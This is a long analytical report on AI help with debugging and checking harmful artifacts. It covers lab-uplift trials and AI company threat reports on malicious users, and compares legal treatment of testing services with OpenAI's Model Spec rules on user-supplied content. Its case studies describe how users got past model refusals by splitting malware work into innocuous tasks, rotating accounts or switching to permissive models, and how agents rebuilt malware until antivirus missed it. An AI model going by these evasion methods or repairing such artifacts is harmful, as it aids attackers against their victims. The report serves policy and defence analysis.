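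The expert who writes a test question has also done part of the user's work by noticing that the experiment failed, picking out the relevant facts and describing them in the right terms. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know what to ask, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. In their cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the web group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

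Practical skill is the other obvious difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. But the web group did better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even though people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks. It also means that a lack of practical skill can't explain all of the trial's results.

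Finally, the main outcome required success at every central task. Since most people were failing at cloning or virus production, better results in cell culture could hardly raise the completion rate, just as improving the strong steps of the invented ten-step plan would do little for its overall chance of success.

### Which results are about troubleshooting?

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test only troubleshooting. The test-taker is given a protocol and a failure, and has to identify the fault or its correction. The Virology Capabilities Test mostly tests troubleshooting but includes other questions about laboratory methods. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test mixes troubleshooting with obscure facts.

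The studies of people cover more than troubleshooting. The overall result from Zhang and colleagues combines it with factual questions, coding and design, so only their result on the virology test provides much evidence about checking tasks. Hong and colleagues measured all kinds of assistance together. Their participants could ask AI to plan an experiment, suggest materials or explain why the last attempt had failed.

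The estimate of 1.42 therefore does not measure the uplift from help with diagnosis or repair alone. That uplift could be higher, if beginners mostly get stuck when something goes wrong, or lower, if AI mainly helped them get started. A trial could measure it by giving all participants the same faulty protocol and letting only half of them ask an AI what was wrong with it.

### What later models may change

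The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models have probably improved on some of their weaknesses. The clearest case is cloning, where incorrect sequences and materials held the AI group back. *LABBench2* reports that models have since passed human level on LAB-Bench's original cloning problems, although the human scores on those problems come with caveats. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems trained for biology that make far fewer errors when analysing sequences and writing protocols.

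OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-5's changes made one cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. A model that can do this may be very useful to a skilled laboratory. It is less clear that a beginner could use the same advice, since participants in the trial who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

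Better models won't by themselves teach someone to handle cells, but tools built around the models might reduce the need for that skill. Hong and colleagues mention guided interfaces, augmented reality and links to automated laboratory equipment, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, recommends running new trials about every six months. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps people outside them.

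## What have malicious users asked chatbots to debug?

Most public evidence about malicious users comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts and publish case studies of some that they ban. These case studies include a good deal of debugging. Much of it concerns faults that any programmer might have, such as a failed web request, but in harmful programs.

### One account for each fix

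OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to work on malware for Windows. The developer hid the malware in a fake copy of a popular tool that draws a crosshair over a video game. Anyone who ran the copy also started a program designed to steal login details and send data to the attacker.

The developer took unusual care to stay hidden. They opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then switched to a new one. No single conversation would have revealed much of the project.

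At least three of the requests were for debugging. In one, the developer gave the model code containing a web request that did not work and asked it to find the problem. In another, they wanted help with errors in the certificates that secure a web connection. A third concerned code meant to message the attacker whenever the malware infected a new victim. Someone building an online shop could have had the first two problems, but the third would be hard to explain innocently if the model could see what the message was for.

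The developer also asked for new features and for a way to change the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus software. OpenAI does not say which requests the model refused, if any, or whether the fixes worked.

OpenAI's abuse detection found the accounts despite the precautions, and the company banned them. The service hosting the fake tool took it down. OpenAI thought the malware had probably infected some people's devices but saw no sign that it had spread widely. It described the malware's capabilities as "not particularly novel" and concluded that the developer had been trying to work faster.

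That conclusion is about the finished malware, not how much the fixes added. A working password stealer is much more harmful than one that crashes, even if it is unoriginal. The developer knew Windows well, though, so they could probably have solved some of these problems with a search engine and more time.

### Refusing the whole and helping with the parts

Four months later, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) described accounts that OpenAI linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the operators had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to prototype and troubleshoot components for stealing passwords and for working inside computers they had already broken into.

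The model refused direct requests for malicious content, including programs that record what a victim types. The operators therefore asked for components that OpenAI says were not malicious in themselves, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some requests needed deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were for routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. Unlike the ScopeCreep developer, these operators returned to the same code across many conversations. OpenAI found no evidence that they gained capabilities or directions unavailable from several public sources.

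Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, later reported much the same pattern. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian developer who was building malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

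In another Iranian case, a provincial surveillance unit used Claude to build, debug and release tools for identifying social media users, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of the requests about the software. Companies' rules generally forbid both kinds of help, so the explicit requests were probably just easier to recognise.

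In October 2025, OpenAI published two other case studies that involve debugging. *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025) covers accounts whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. The users wanted help with debugging or modifying their tools and with phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. They asked the model to adjust the emails' tone or swap in regional terms, but left in obvious giveaways such as implausible contact details. OpenAI concluded that the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency", including quicker adjustments when something failed.

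The other, *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025), describes users who debugged scripts for extracting saved passwords and troubleshot software that handled cryptocurrency. OpenAI put many of these requests in a dual-use "gray zone" because ordinary developers make them too. It again found no evidence of novel capabilities.

### How common is debugging?

Google's reports suggest that it is very common for attackers to ask chatbots for help with debugging. According to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google's threat intelligence group, attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

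The February edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* (2026), gives examples of state-backed hacking groups using Gemini. A Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week to troubleshoot code and do research. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's policies. Another Chinese group, APT41, wanted real-time troubleshooting and explanations of publicly available tools. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini for debugging while developing new malware. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to the groups, and said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

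*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observations of what the users did, using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Malware development was the most common specific activity, found in 560 accounts (67 per cent). Users of only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude to help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

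These counts do not separate debugging from writing new code. ATT&CK classifies what an attacker is doing, so a user who asks for a new password stealer and one who asks why his existing one crashes would both count under malware development. Guru and colleagues describe the activity as building and refining. OpenAI's categories have the same limitation. In the ScopeCreep case, "LLM Aided Development" covers both troubleshooting certificate errors and compiling a new malicious file. Google's February and May reports give no counts of debugging. These reports show that malicious users ask chatbots to fix things, but not how often, or how the models' answers to those requests compare with their answers to requests for new code.

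In the second half of the year, observations of users developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent, while those of users looking up accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9 per cent. The share of users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Better detection may explain part of that rise, and the rating measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded. These changes still suggest that more users were asking for help during attacks and not only while preparing for them.

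### From fixing a fault to running the whole test cycle

Many of the users in Anthropic's September report used Claude as an agent that could edit the code, run it, look at the result and repeat. When a chatbot only explains an error, the user has to apply the fix and try again.

The clearest example is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. Its operators treated detection of their malware as a bug and set up AI agents to fix it. The agents checked whether security products could detect the malware. If one did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

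A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks used Claude to develop and debug an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. In the same session, the activist also used Claude to build a test environment for the exploit, which then worked on at least four victims' websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates automated a similar process. Its AI agents wrote exploits, tested them on laboratory copies of security products and edited them until they worked.

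Some cases involve weapons. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one copy writing code and another reviewing it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude why. Anthropic does not say how Claude replied. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the company has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

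This is probably the closest published case to the extortionist with his error message, since the user wants to know why a weapon does not work. But a rocket can fail because of its motor, structure or wiring, and an assistant that sees only code and flight data may be unable to find the cause. The group had also used Claude to develop the guidance software, so Claude may have been diagnosing its own mistakes. If so, the software would not count as an artifact, which is defined as something the assistant did not write. When agents write and test in the same session, it becomes hard to separate checking from writing.

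A user working on a Chinese defence project had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, which Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy. After each draft, Claude played a hostile expert reviewer, and the user applied the criticisms to the next version. Anthropic says this shortened the normal cycle of human review. Such a critique can reveal a weak step in a plan, though its immediate purpose here was to improve the proposal.

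A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. They ran it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. According to Anthropic, the team designed the drones to choose targets and detonate without human approval.

### The biology cases

Anthropic's report also includes five biology cases, and the company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform. These cases are much less clear-cut, since Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It includes them because the research could support biological weapons and because the users evaded its regional restrictions or its safeguards.

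None of the five cases describes a user asking why a dangerous experiment had failed. In the closest case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude on a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude helped plan the study, analyse data, interpret experiments and edit the write-up. Anthropic's safety filters kept this work on its weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, the filters blocked a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. Two more cases involved designing or redesigning toxins, and in the last, Claude drafted a grant application in about an hour.

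The laboratory trials are therefore still better evidence on whether AI can help a beginner rescue a failed experiment, because Anthropic's cases involve trained researchers, who already have much of the practical skill that the beginners in the trials lacked.

### Faster, or new?

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI continued to see attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining novel offensive capability. By then the company had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules. The debugging cases from 2025 fit this description well, since the users already had tools and a plan and mostly needed help with details.

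In May 2026, Google reported the first attack code it believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A group of criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them in time. Google was highly confident that the group had used an AI model (though probably not Gemini), partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This counts against the claim that AI misuse in general is "not new", but it is weaker evidence about debugging, because the main achievement was finding and exploiting the flaw.

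Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test whether sample exploits for them worked. Google says this gave the group a more reliable collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Even if every technique in the collection were old, the group would be able to do something it could not do before.

Anthropic similarly says that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented flaw, but the general method was familiar. Anthropic argues that the economics have changed instead. The activist pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them, which the company says would previously have taken a team. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026)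 was describing a shift to autonomous attacks.

"Faster, not new" is still a reasonable description of the methods, but it is no longer very reassuring about the harm, because speed matters when attackers and defenders are trying to outpace each other. Security companies used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a piece of malware, because its developers had to rebuild it. If agents can rebuild malware faster than defenders can detect it, which Anthropic thinks is possible at least in theory, defenders lose much of that time.

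The phrase also depends on a generous baseline. OpenAI compared its models' help with what users could have found in public sources, not with what they would have found and managed to apply, which none of the case studies measures. OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" of new capabilities and Anthropic's claim that one person did the work of a team are both judgements by investigators who could not see what would have happened without the model.

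### Only the users who were caught

All these cases involve users whom a company detected and then chose to write about. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the activity. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Companies therefore tend to publish dramatic cases, and they probably detect careless users more often than careful ones. These biases may have opposite effects, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is larger.

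The reports may also overstate or understate how often malicious users ask for debugging. Investigators can more easily recognise a user who pastes in a malicious program than one who types a short question. But an isolated error message from a new account looks innocent, and a developer more careful than the one behind ScopeCreep might never attract attention.

Each company also sees only part of what a user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In one of the biology cases, the developer of a platform had modified it to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, where no AI company can monitor its use.

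Asking for a repair can still be risky for the user, because it often means handing over the artifact. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script for controlling infected computers. The script contained the address of the group's server and its encryption key, so sending it revealed both to Google, whether or not Gemini fixed it. Google used what it learned to disrupt the campaign. OpenAI likewise says it had the chance to find the ScopeCreep operation at what looked like an early stage because the developer used ChatGPT.

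## How does the law treat people who only test or repair?

Long before AI agents could test malware, its developers paid websites to check whether antivirus software would catch it. A US appeals court has rejected the argument that the people behind such a website only ran a test and that the customer alone was responsible for any crime that followed. US rules on arms exports and nuclear secrets also restrict checking and repair, but they depend more on whether the checker had permission than on what the checker intended.

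### The Scan4You case

Scan4You let users check whether antivirus programs would detect a file or web address, but it repaired nothing. According to the Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Latvia, ran it from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users. One customer tested malware that thieves then used to take about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops. Another connected Scan4You directly to Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers.

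In May 2018 a jury convicted Bondars of conspiring to violate the main US law against hacking, conspiring to commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), and aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The judge found losses of $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

After the verdict, a senior official said in the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* that the department considers people who enable hackers' crimes "just as culpable as the hackers". The legal test is narrower. Under federal law, a person aids and abets a crime by taking an active step to further it, intending to make it easier to commit. Prosecutors can prove intent by showing that the person actively took part while knowing the extent and character of the scheme.

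Bondars appealed, saying that he had built a legitimate service, knew nothing of any individual user's criminal plans and never dealt with customers directly. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Judge Diaz (2020) upheld all three convictions. The opinion is not binding precedent, but it describes in some detail what Bondars knew. He and his partner, a childhood friend named Jurijs Martisevs, had used Scan4You to develop malware of their own. They advertised the service on hacking forums and made agreements with prolific hackers. When an article called Scan4You perhaps the best-known service of its kind, Martisevs told Bondars, "This is all about us". They discussed scaling back, then carried on as usual. Martisevs testified that they both knew they were committing crimes.

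Diaz explained why selling a test could show criminal intent by comparing the seller to a man who sold blank plastic cards that his buyers turned into counterfeit credit cards. The blanks were legal and he never used one himself, but nobody would have bought them except to commit fraud, so an earlier court inferred that he intended the fraud. Diaz contrasted this with a case in which prosecutors charged a garden supply shop owner and his employee with conspiring to help people grow marijuana. That indictment failed because it listed lawful acts without alleging that the two knew of a crime and meant to further it.

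Lawful scanning services run much the same test as Scan4You. According to the Department of Justice, these services share data about uploaded files with the antivirus industry and tell their users so, whereas Scan4You promised secrecy. A criminal who tests malware on a lawful service therefore risks helping antivirus companies recognise it, while on Scan4You he could keep testing new versions without that risk.

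### AVCheck and the tools that hide malware

Similar services kept operating after Scan4You closed. On 27 May 2025, American authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized four web domains. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* identifies one as AVCheck.net, which Dutch police called one of the largest services criminals used to test malware against antivirus software.

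The operation also targeted crypting, which the Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could test malware with AVCheck, repair it with crypting if it was detected, and repeat until it passed. The AI agents in the Russian espionage operation did both the testing and the repair themselves.

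Investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and concluded that the services were designed for cybercrime. They also alleged that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups. According to The Record, the FBI had connected one of the other three domains to at least 37 further investigations. A seizure takes a website offline without deciding whether its operators are guilty, so the AVCheck operation is weaker evidence than the Bondars case of what the law prohibits.

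### Repairing weapons for foreigners

The United States controls exports of military assistance as well as weapons. The *Defense service* entry in the Code of Federal Regulations covers assistance to foreign persons with "defense articles", meaning weapons and other controlled military items. It lists testing, repair, maintenance and even destruction alongside design and manufacture. It does not name diagnosis, but an engineer who explained to a foreign army why its missile fails would almost certainly be assisting in the repair.

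Americans who provide such services generally need government approval. Under a related rule, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, they need it even if all the information they rely on is public, so they would still need it if a user could have found the same facts online. The rule controls the act of assisting, which may involve choosing the relevant facts and applying them to a particular weapon.

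The regulations do treat some repairs more leniently than upgrades. An exemption for certain allied governments, which the trade site CustomsMobile reproduces, covers inspection, testing, calibration and repair, including replacing a defective part with an equivalent one. It also covers changes that only make a weapon more reliable or easier to maintain, but not changes that improve its performance. The Code of Federal Regulations makes a similar distinction for American military items that enter the country temporarily for servicing.

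The exemption covers equipment that an ally already holds with American permission, and a repair mostly restores what the government had agreed to, so the exemption doesn't show that repair is generally less serious than creation. The extortionist's program may never have worked, and nobody approved it, so getting it to run for the first time is closer to finishing its manufacture than to servicing it.

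### When a verdict is a disclosure

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons secrets, restricts even confirming whether published information is correct. Classified facts sometimes appear in newspapers or on websites, alongside guesses and mistakes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) prohibits people with access to the secrets from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy or classification status of such material. Publishing a secret does not automatically declassify it.

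According to the regulation, comments can do further damage by confirming a secret's location, its secrecy or its accuracy. A weapons designer would help a reader who has five published accounts of a weapon by pointing to the accurate one, much as it would help the extortionist with five programs to learn which one works.

The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) bans comments about technical accuracy in general, which would seem to rule out denials as well as confirmations. Anyone who intentionally verifies a secret to a person without clearance risks administrative or criminal penalties. Staff also must not write notes on an article that indicate which passages are accurate, or build a collection containing only articles with classified information in them, since the selection would give the secrets away. Merely reading an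 unmarked article doesn't count as a comment, and neither does collecting articles on a broad subject such as nuclear weapons.

Refusing to answer can also confirm a claim, if staff say "no comment" only when the claim is true. The bulletin therefore suggests a standard reply for a whole subject area, such as "We do not comment on this type of information". An AI assistant could similarly reveal which weapon designs are sound by criticising the faulty ones but refusing to discuss the others.

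The policy allows exceptions, through official procedures, when the department needs to discuss a leaked document for reasons of safety or public health. The policy also may not be permanent. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which these regulations would expire after five years unless the department extended them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections.

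An assistant's verdict is usually weaker evidence than a weapons designer's, because the designer has seen secret information and the assistant works from public information. But a user doesn't need certainty, and an assistant that is right most of the time can still help him choose which design to try first.

### Translators and the Mehanna case

Translators work on material that other people wrote, though they don't test or repair it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, which tested whether models do such work on harmful texts, reports that the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession. The paper's example is material about producing weapons. On this account, the duty to refuse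 depends on what the text could do, even if the translator adds nothing to it. The code is a professional standard, so breaking it is not necessarily a crime.

The paper also cites the prosecution of Tarek Mehanna, an American whom a jury convicted of terrorism offences, and says that his support for al-Qaeda included translating extremist books and videos. The court record is less clear about the translations. Mehanna translated Arabic videos and texts into English for the website Tibyan Publications (Pochon, 2013), but two expert witnesses at the trial disagreed about the site's relationship with al-Qaeda. Mehanna had also travelled to Yemen in 2004, and told federal agents that he went to visit Islamic schools.

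In *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), the First Circuit upheld Tarek Mehanna's convictions on four terrorism counts and three counts of making or conspiring to make false statements, for which he had received 210 months in prison. The court explained that three of the terrorism counts rested on two separate sets of activities, his trip to Yemen and his translations. In a passage that Just Security quotes, it said it had "no occasion" to examine whether the translations would have been enough, because the evidence about Yemen supported the convictions by itself.

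That decision does not show how much the translations contributed to the jury's verdict. The appeals court could uphold the verdict without them, so the case does not establish that translating extremist material is a crime in itself. Lawfare similarly concluded that the decision would not be the important free-speech precedent many had expected.

### What makes checking unlawful?

In the Scan4You case, Bondars's knowledge and intent distinguished his crime from an ordinary technical service. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of conspiring to aid and abet an offence only if it found that he knew someone was committing or about to commit that offence and intended to help. A vague suspicion that some customers might be criminals would not satisfy that wording. But Diaz noted that the law did not require Bondars to know who everyone in the conspiracy was.

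The size of the contribution matters less than the idea of marginal uplift would suggest. The federal standard for aiding and abetting does not consider whether the same help was available elsewhere. Scan4You had competitors, so a hacker whom Bondars turned away might have run the same test with one of them. The Ninth Circuit's *Aiding and Abetting*, a model jury instruction with commentary, adds that the help need not facilitate every element of the crime. A substantial role can still be evidence of guilt, and Diaz pointed out that Bondars oversaw the technical side of Scan4You and took half the proceeds.

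The export and secrecy rules are mainly about whether the person had permission. A physicist with a security clearance who corrects a classified detail in a newspaper article breaks the no-comment rule even if she only wants to inform readers. An engineer who repairs a foreign army's radar may need approval no matter how peaceful he thinks that army is. Such rules make sense when one wrong disclosure could do great damage and officials can decide in advance whom to trust.

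### Where the comparison with an AI assistant fails

The jury that convicted Bondars heard five days of evidence, including years of private messages and his partner's testimony. An assistant often has only the material it is asked to check and a sentence or two from a stranger. Some users, such as the ScopeCreep developer, who kept changing accounts, deliberately reveal even less.

The reasoning about blank cards does not transfer well either. The court could infer the seller's intent because the cards had no buyers apart from the fraudsters. Malware analysts, teachers and administrators have good reasons to ask an assistant about malware, so a request to check a piece of malware is much weaker evidence of a crime.

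Permission is at least as hard to establish. A weapons designer knows she has a clearance and can ask a colleague whether a subject is classified. An assistant usually cannot confirm a user's nationality, employer or licence, and it may not know that a published claim is secret. An assistant that applied the no-comment policy to everything that might be dangerous would refuse both the administrator and the extortionist.

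The Scan4You case is a better comparison for the company that runs an assistant than for the assistant's individual answers. The company decides how to advertise its product, and it can look for patterns across many accounts and act on what it finds. OpenAI and Google have both disrupted malicious users' operations using material those users gave their models, which makes the companies more like the lawful scanning services than like Scan4You. An individual answer can still do harm, because a malware developer may get a working fix before the company notices him.

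## What do AI companies' rules say about material the user supplies?

An AI company cannot investigate every user, so it has to decide in advance what its assistant will do with material from strangers. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, lets a model rework harmful material that a user supplies but not improve it. This rule makes it fairly clear how a model should respond to several of the six requests about the encrypting program, but not to "Will it work?"

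### What a model may do with supplied text

In the 27 October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) instructs models to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content that the user has provided directly, even if they would normally refuse to produce the result. The permitted tasks include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should translate into German a user's question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. In another, a user uploads a directory of former students, and the model should put their names, class years and phone numbers in a spreadsheet.

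The model may output only material drawn from what the user supplied. It must not add harmful content, refine dangerous details, fill in missing parts or try to "clarify or correct instructions" intended for harmful or illicit activities. It also must not fetch harmful text for a user who supplies only a title or web address.

The rule covers only information, so calling a forbidden action a "translation" of the user's file doesn't make it acceptable. A model may summarise a harmful text for a researcher, but it may not supply new harmful material for research or any other good cause, however legitimate it seems.

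The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Models could transform "restricted" content, which included dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The rule was stricter for sexual content involving minors, which models could not transform even if the user supplied it.

The transformation rule and the ban on helping with illicit behaviour both have the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so neither users nor the developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override them. When two rules at this level conflict, the model should do nothing, so it should refuse to summarise a plan if the summary would also help someone carry it out. Instructions inside the supplied material normally have no authority. If the encrypting program contained a comment with instructions for any AI reading it to repair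 the code, the model should ignore the comment.

### Why OpenAI permits so much

OpenAI reasons that transforming content the user already has adds minimal risk. Many tools without advanced AI can also encode, format, spell-check or translate text. And some people have legitimate reasons to process harmful material, such as content moderation.

This is an argument about marginal uplift, with ordinary software as the alternative to the assistant. It works well for the spreadsheet of former students. It is weaker for summarising and analysing, which OpenAI permits but doesn't include among the things that simpler tools can do. A spelling checker can't explain code to an extortionist who bought a program he can't read. Likewise, someone whose laboratory protocol is in a language he can't read doesn't yet have the information in it. The risk in such cases may still be small, but "minimal" is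 an assumption about typical users, not something OpenAI has measured.

Correcting grammar is usually harmless, but in a fraudulent email bad grammar may be what warns the victim, so correcting it could help the fraud succeed. The ban on correcting harmful "instructions" doesn't obviously apply, because an email to a victim isn't instructions for committing a crime. A model that recognised the fraud should refuse under the separate ban on helping with illicit behaviour, but a well-written fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one.

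OpenAI accepts that the Model Spec doesn't specifically address some kinds of misuse, including spam and scams, because the harm depends on what people do with the output. OpenAI relies mainly on measures outside the model to deal with these. For misuse of transformations of user-supplied material, the measures may include blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity. OpenAI says the model often lacks the context to judge such misuse. This was true in the ScopeCreep case, where the developer used each account for a single conversation.

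### Two questions about a bomb

OpenAI's ban on facilitating illicit behaviour covers guidance, instructions, actionable steps and "improvements to user-provided plans". Two examples show how much depends on the user's stated purpose.

In one example, the user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosives. The model should refuse. Refusing to help with the bomb but then giving the volume of an ordinary sphere of that size would also break the rule, because OpenAI describes this as denying the intent but helping anyway. In the other example, the user only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of the same size. The model should work it out (about 4.2 cubic metres) and can add a safety note. Refusing or asking whether the user plans to build the bomb would break the rule.

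OpenAI says the answers differ because helping a user who has indicated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose, even if the model would give the same information in another context. Marginal uplift can't explain the difference, since the arithmetic is the same both times and any calculator can do it. OpenAI's reasoning is closer to that in the Scan4You case, where Bondars's knowledge and intent mattered even though competing services existed.

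A stated purpose would therefore change the answer to all six requests about the encrypting program. If the user says he wants to lock a company's files and demand money, the model should refuse even to tell him what the program does, although it could summarise the same code for someone who gave no reason.

When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, OpenAI wants models to assume good intentions and comply. It also wants them never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That makes some sense, since a competent extortionist would lie and honest users would feel like suspects. But it means the administrator has to think to explain herself without being asked. It also favours users who reveal as little as possible. The ScopeCreep developer's broken web request, on its own, would probably have been given the benefit of the doubt.

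### The six requests under OpenAI's rules

Suppose that the user pastes the encrypting program and the error message and does not mention a purpose. The October 2025 rules then give these answers:

| Request | May the model do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this malicious? | Yes | Classifying is a permitted task |
| What does it do? | Yes, within limits | Summarising and analysing are permitted, but adding harmful detail is not |
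| Will it work? | Unclear | The wording seems to allow a bare verdict, but the reasoning may not support one |
| Why does it fail? | Probably not | Explaining the fault comes close to correcting it |
| Fix it | No | The model would be correcting the program or filling in missing parts |
| Run it and report what happens | Not under this rule | The permission covers information only |

A bare yes or no to "Will it work?" seems to fit OpenAI's wording, because it classifies the program without adding or correcting any code. But OpenAI permits classification because the user gains little from it, and that isn't always true of learning whether something works. The answer would help the extortionist with five programs and one attempt a great deal, and he couldn't easily get it from ordinary software. Neither of OpenAI's two examples of transformation resembles this request, so a model could reasonably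 decide either way on whether the wording covers it.

Diagnosis is also missing from both the permitted and the forbidden tasks. A skilled user often needs only a diagnosis, so a model that explains the fault may have done most of what the rule forbids. The rule may be looser than this if OpenAI meant "instructions" to cover written recipes and plans but not computer code. Even so, the Model Spec separately lists creating cyber weapons among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate, and fixing broken ransomware would be hard to reconcile with that.

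The rule against correcting instructions depends on what the instructions are for, and the encrypting program is for extortion no matter who pastes it. Read literally, the rule would prevent an assistant from repairing the program for the administrator, just as it would for the extortionist. This would matter little to the administrator, but more to a malware analyst who needs a sample to run on a test machine.

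The wording of a request can also change the answer, even when the information needed is much the same. For example, Coveware found that a coding mistake in the Nitrogen ransomware makes it destroy files beyond recovery. A victim who asks what the program does should learn that the files are lost, and a criminal who asks why his recovery tool doesn't work would need much the same fact. The first answer is a summary and the second is a diagnosis. A model could tell the victim that paying is pointless without explaining the coding mistake. The rule doesn't require this, but it would fit the rule's purpose.

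Whether the assistant may run the program depends on other parts of the Model Spec. The transformation rule doesn't forbid running it, but it also doesn't permit it just because the user supplied the program. Running it on a sealed machine might not break any rule.

### Revisions since October 2025

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec three times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 update clarified how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both updates also included minor edits, but the transformation rule isn't in either list of changes.

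The update of 29 October 2026 was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI therefore reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is minimising harm. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention the transformation rule either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. The transformation rule has therefore probably survived in much the same form, though its wording may have changed slightly.

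Some of the new guidance still affects checking tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. If giving a verdict counts as an action, this might be reason enough not to answer "Will it work?", since someone choosing between five attack programs will foreseeably use the one that passes. OpenAI also added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. An administrator whose earlier conversations concern her company's servers could benefit without explaining herself, but a user who opens a new account for every question would give the model no history to use.

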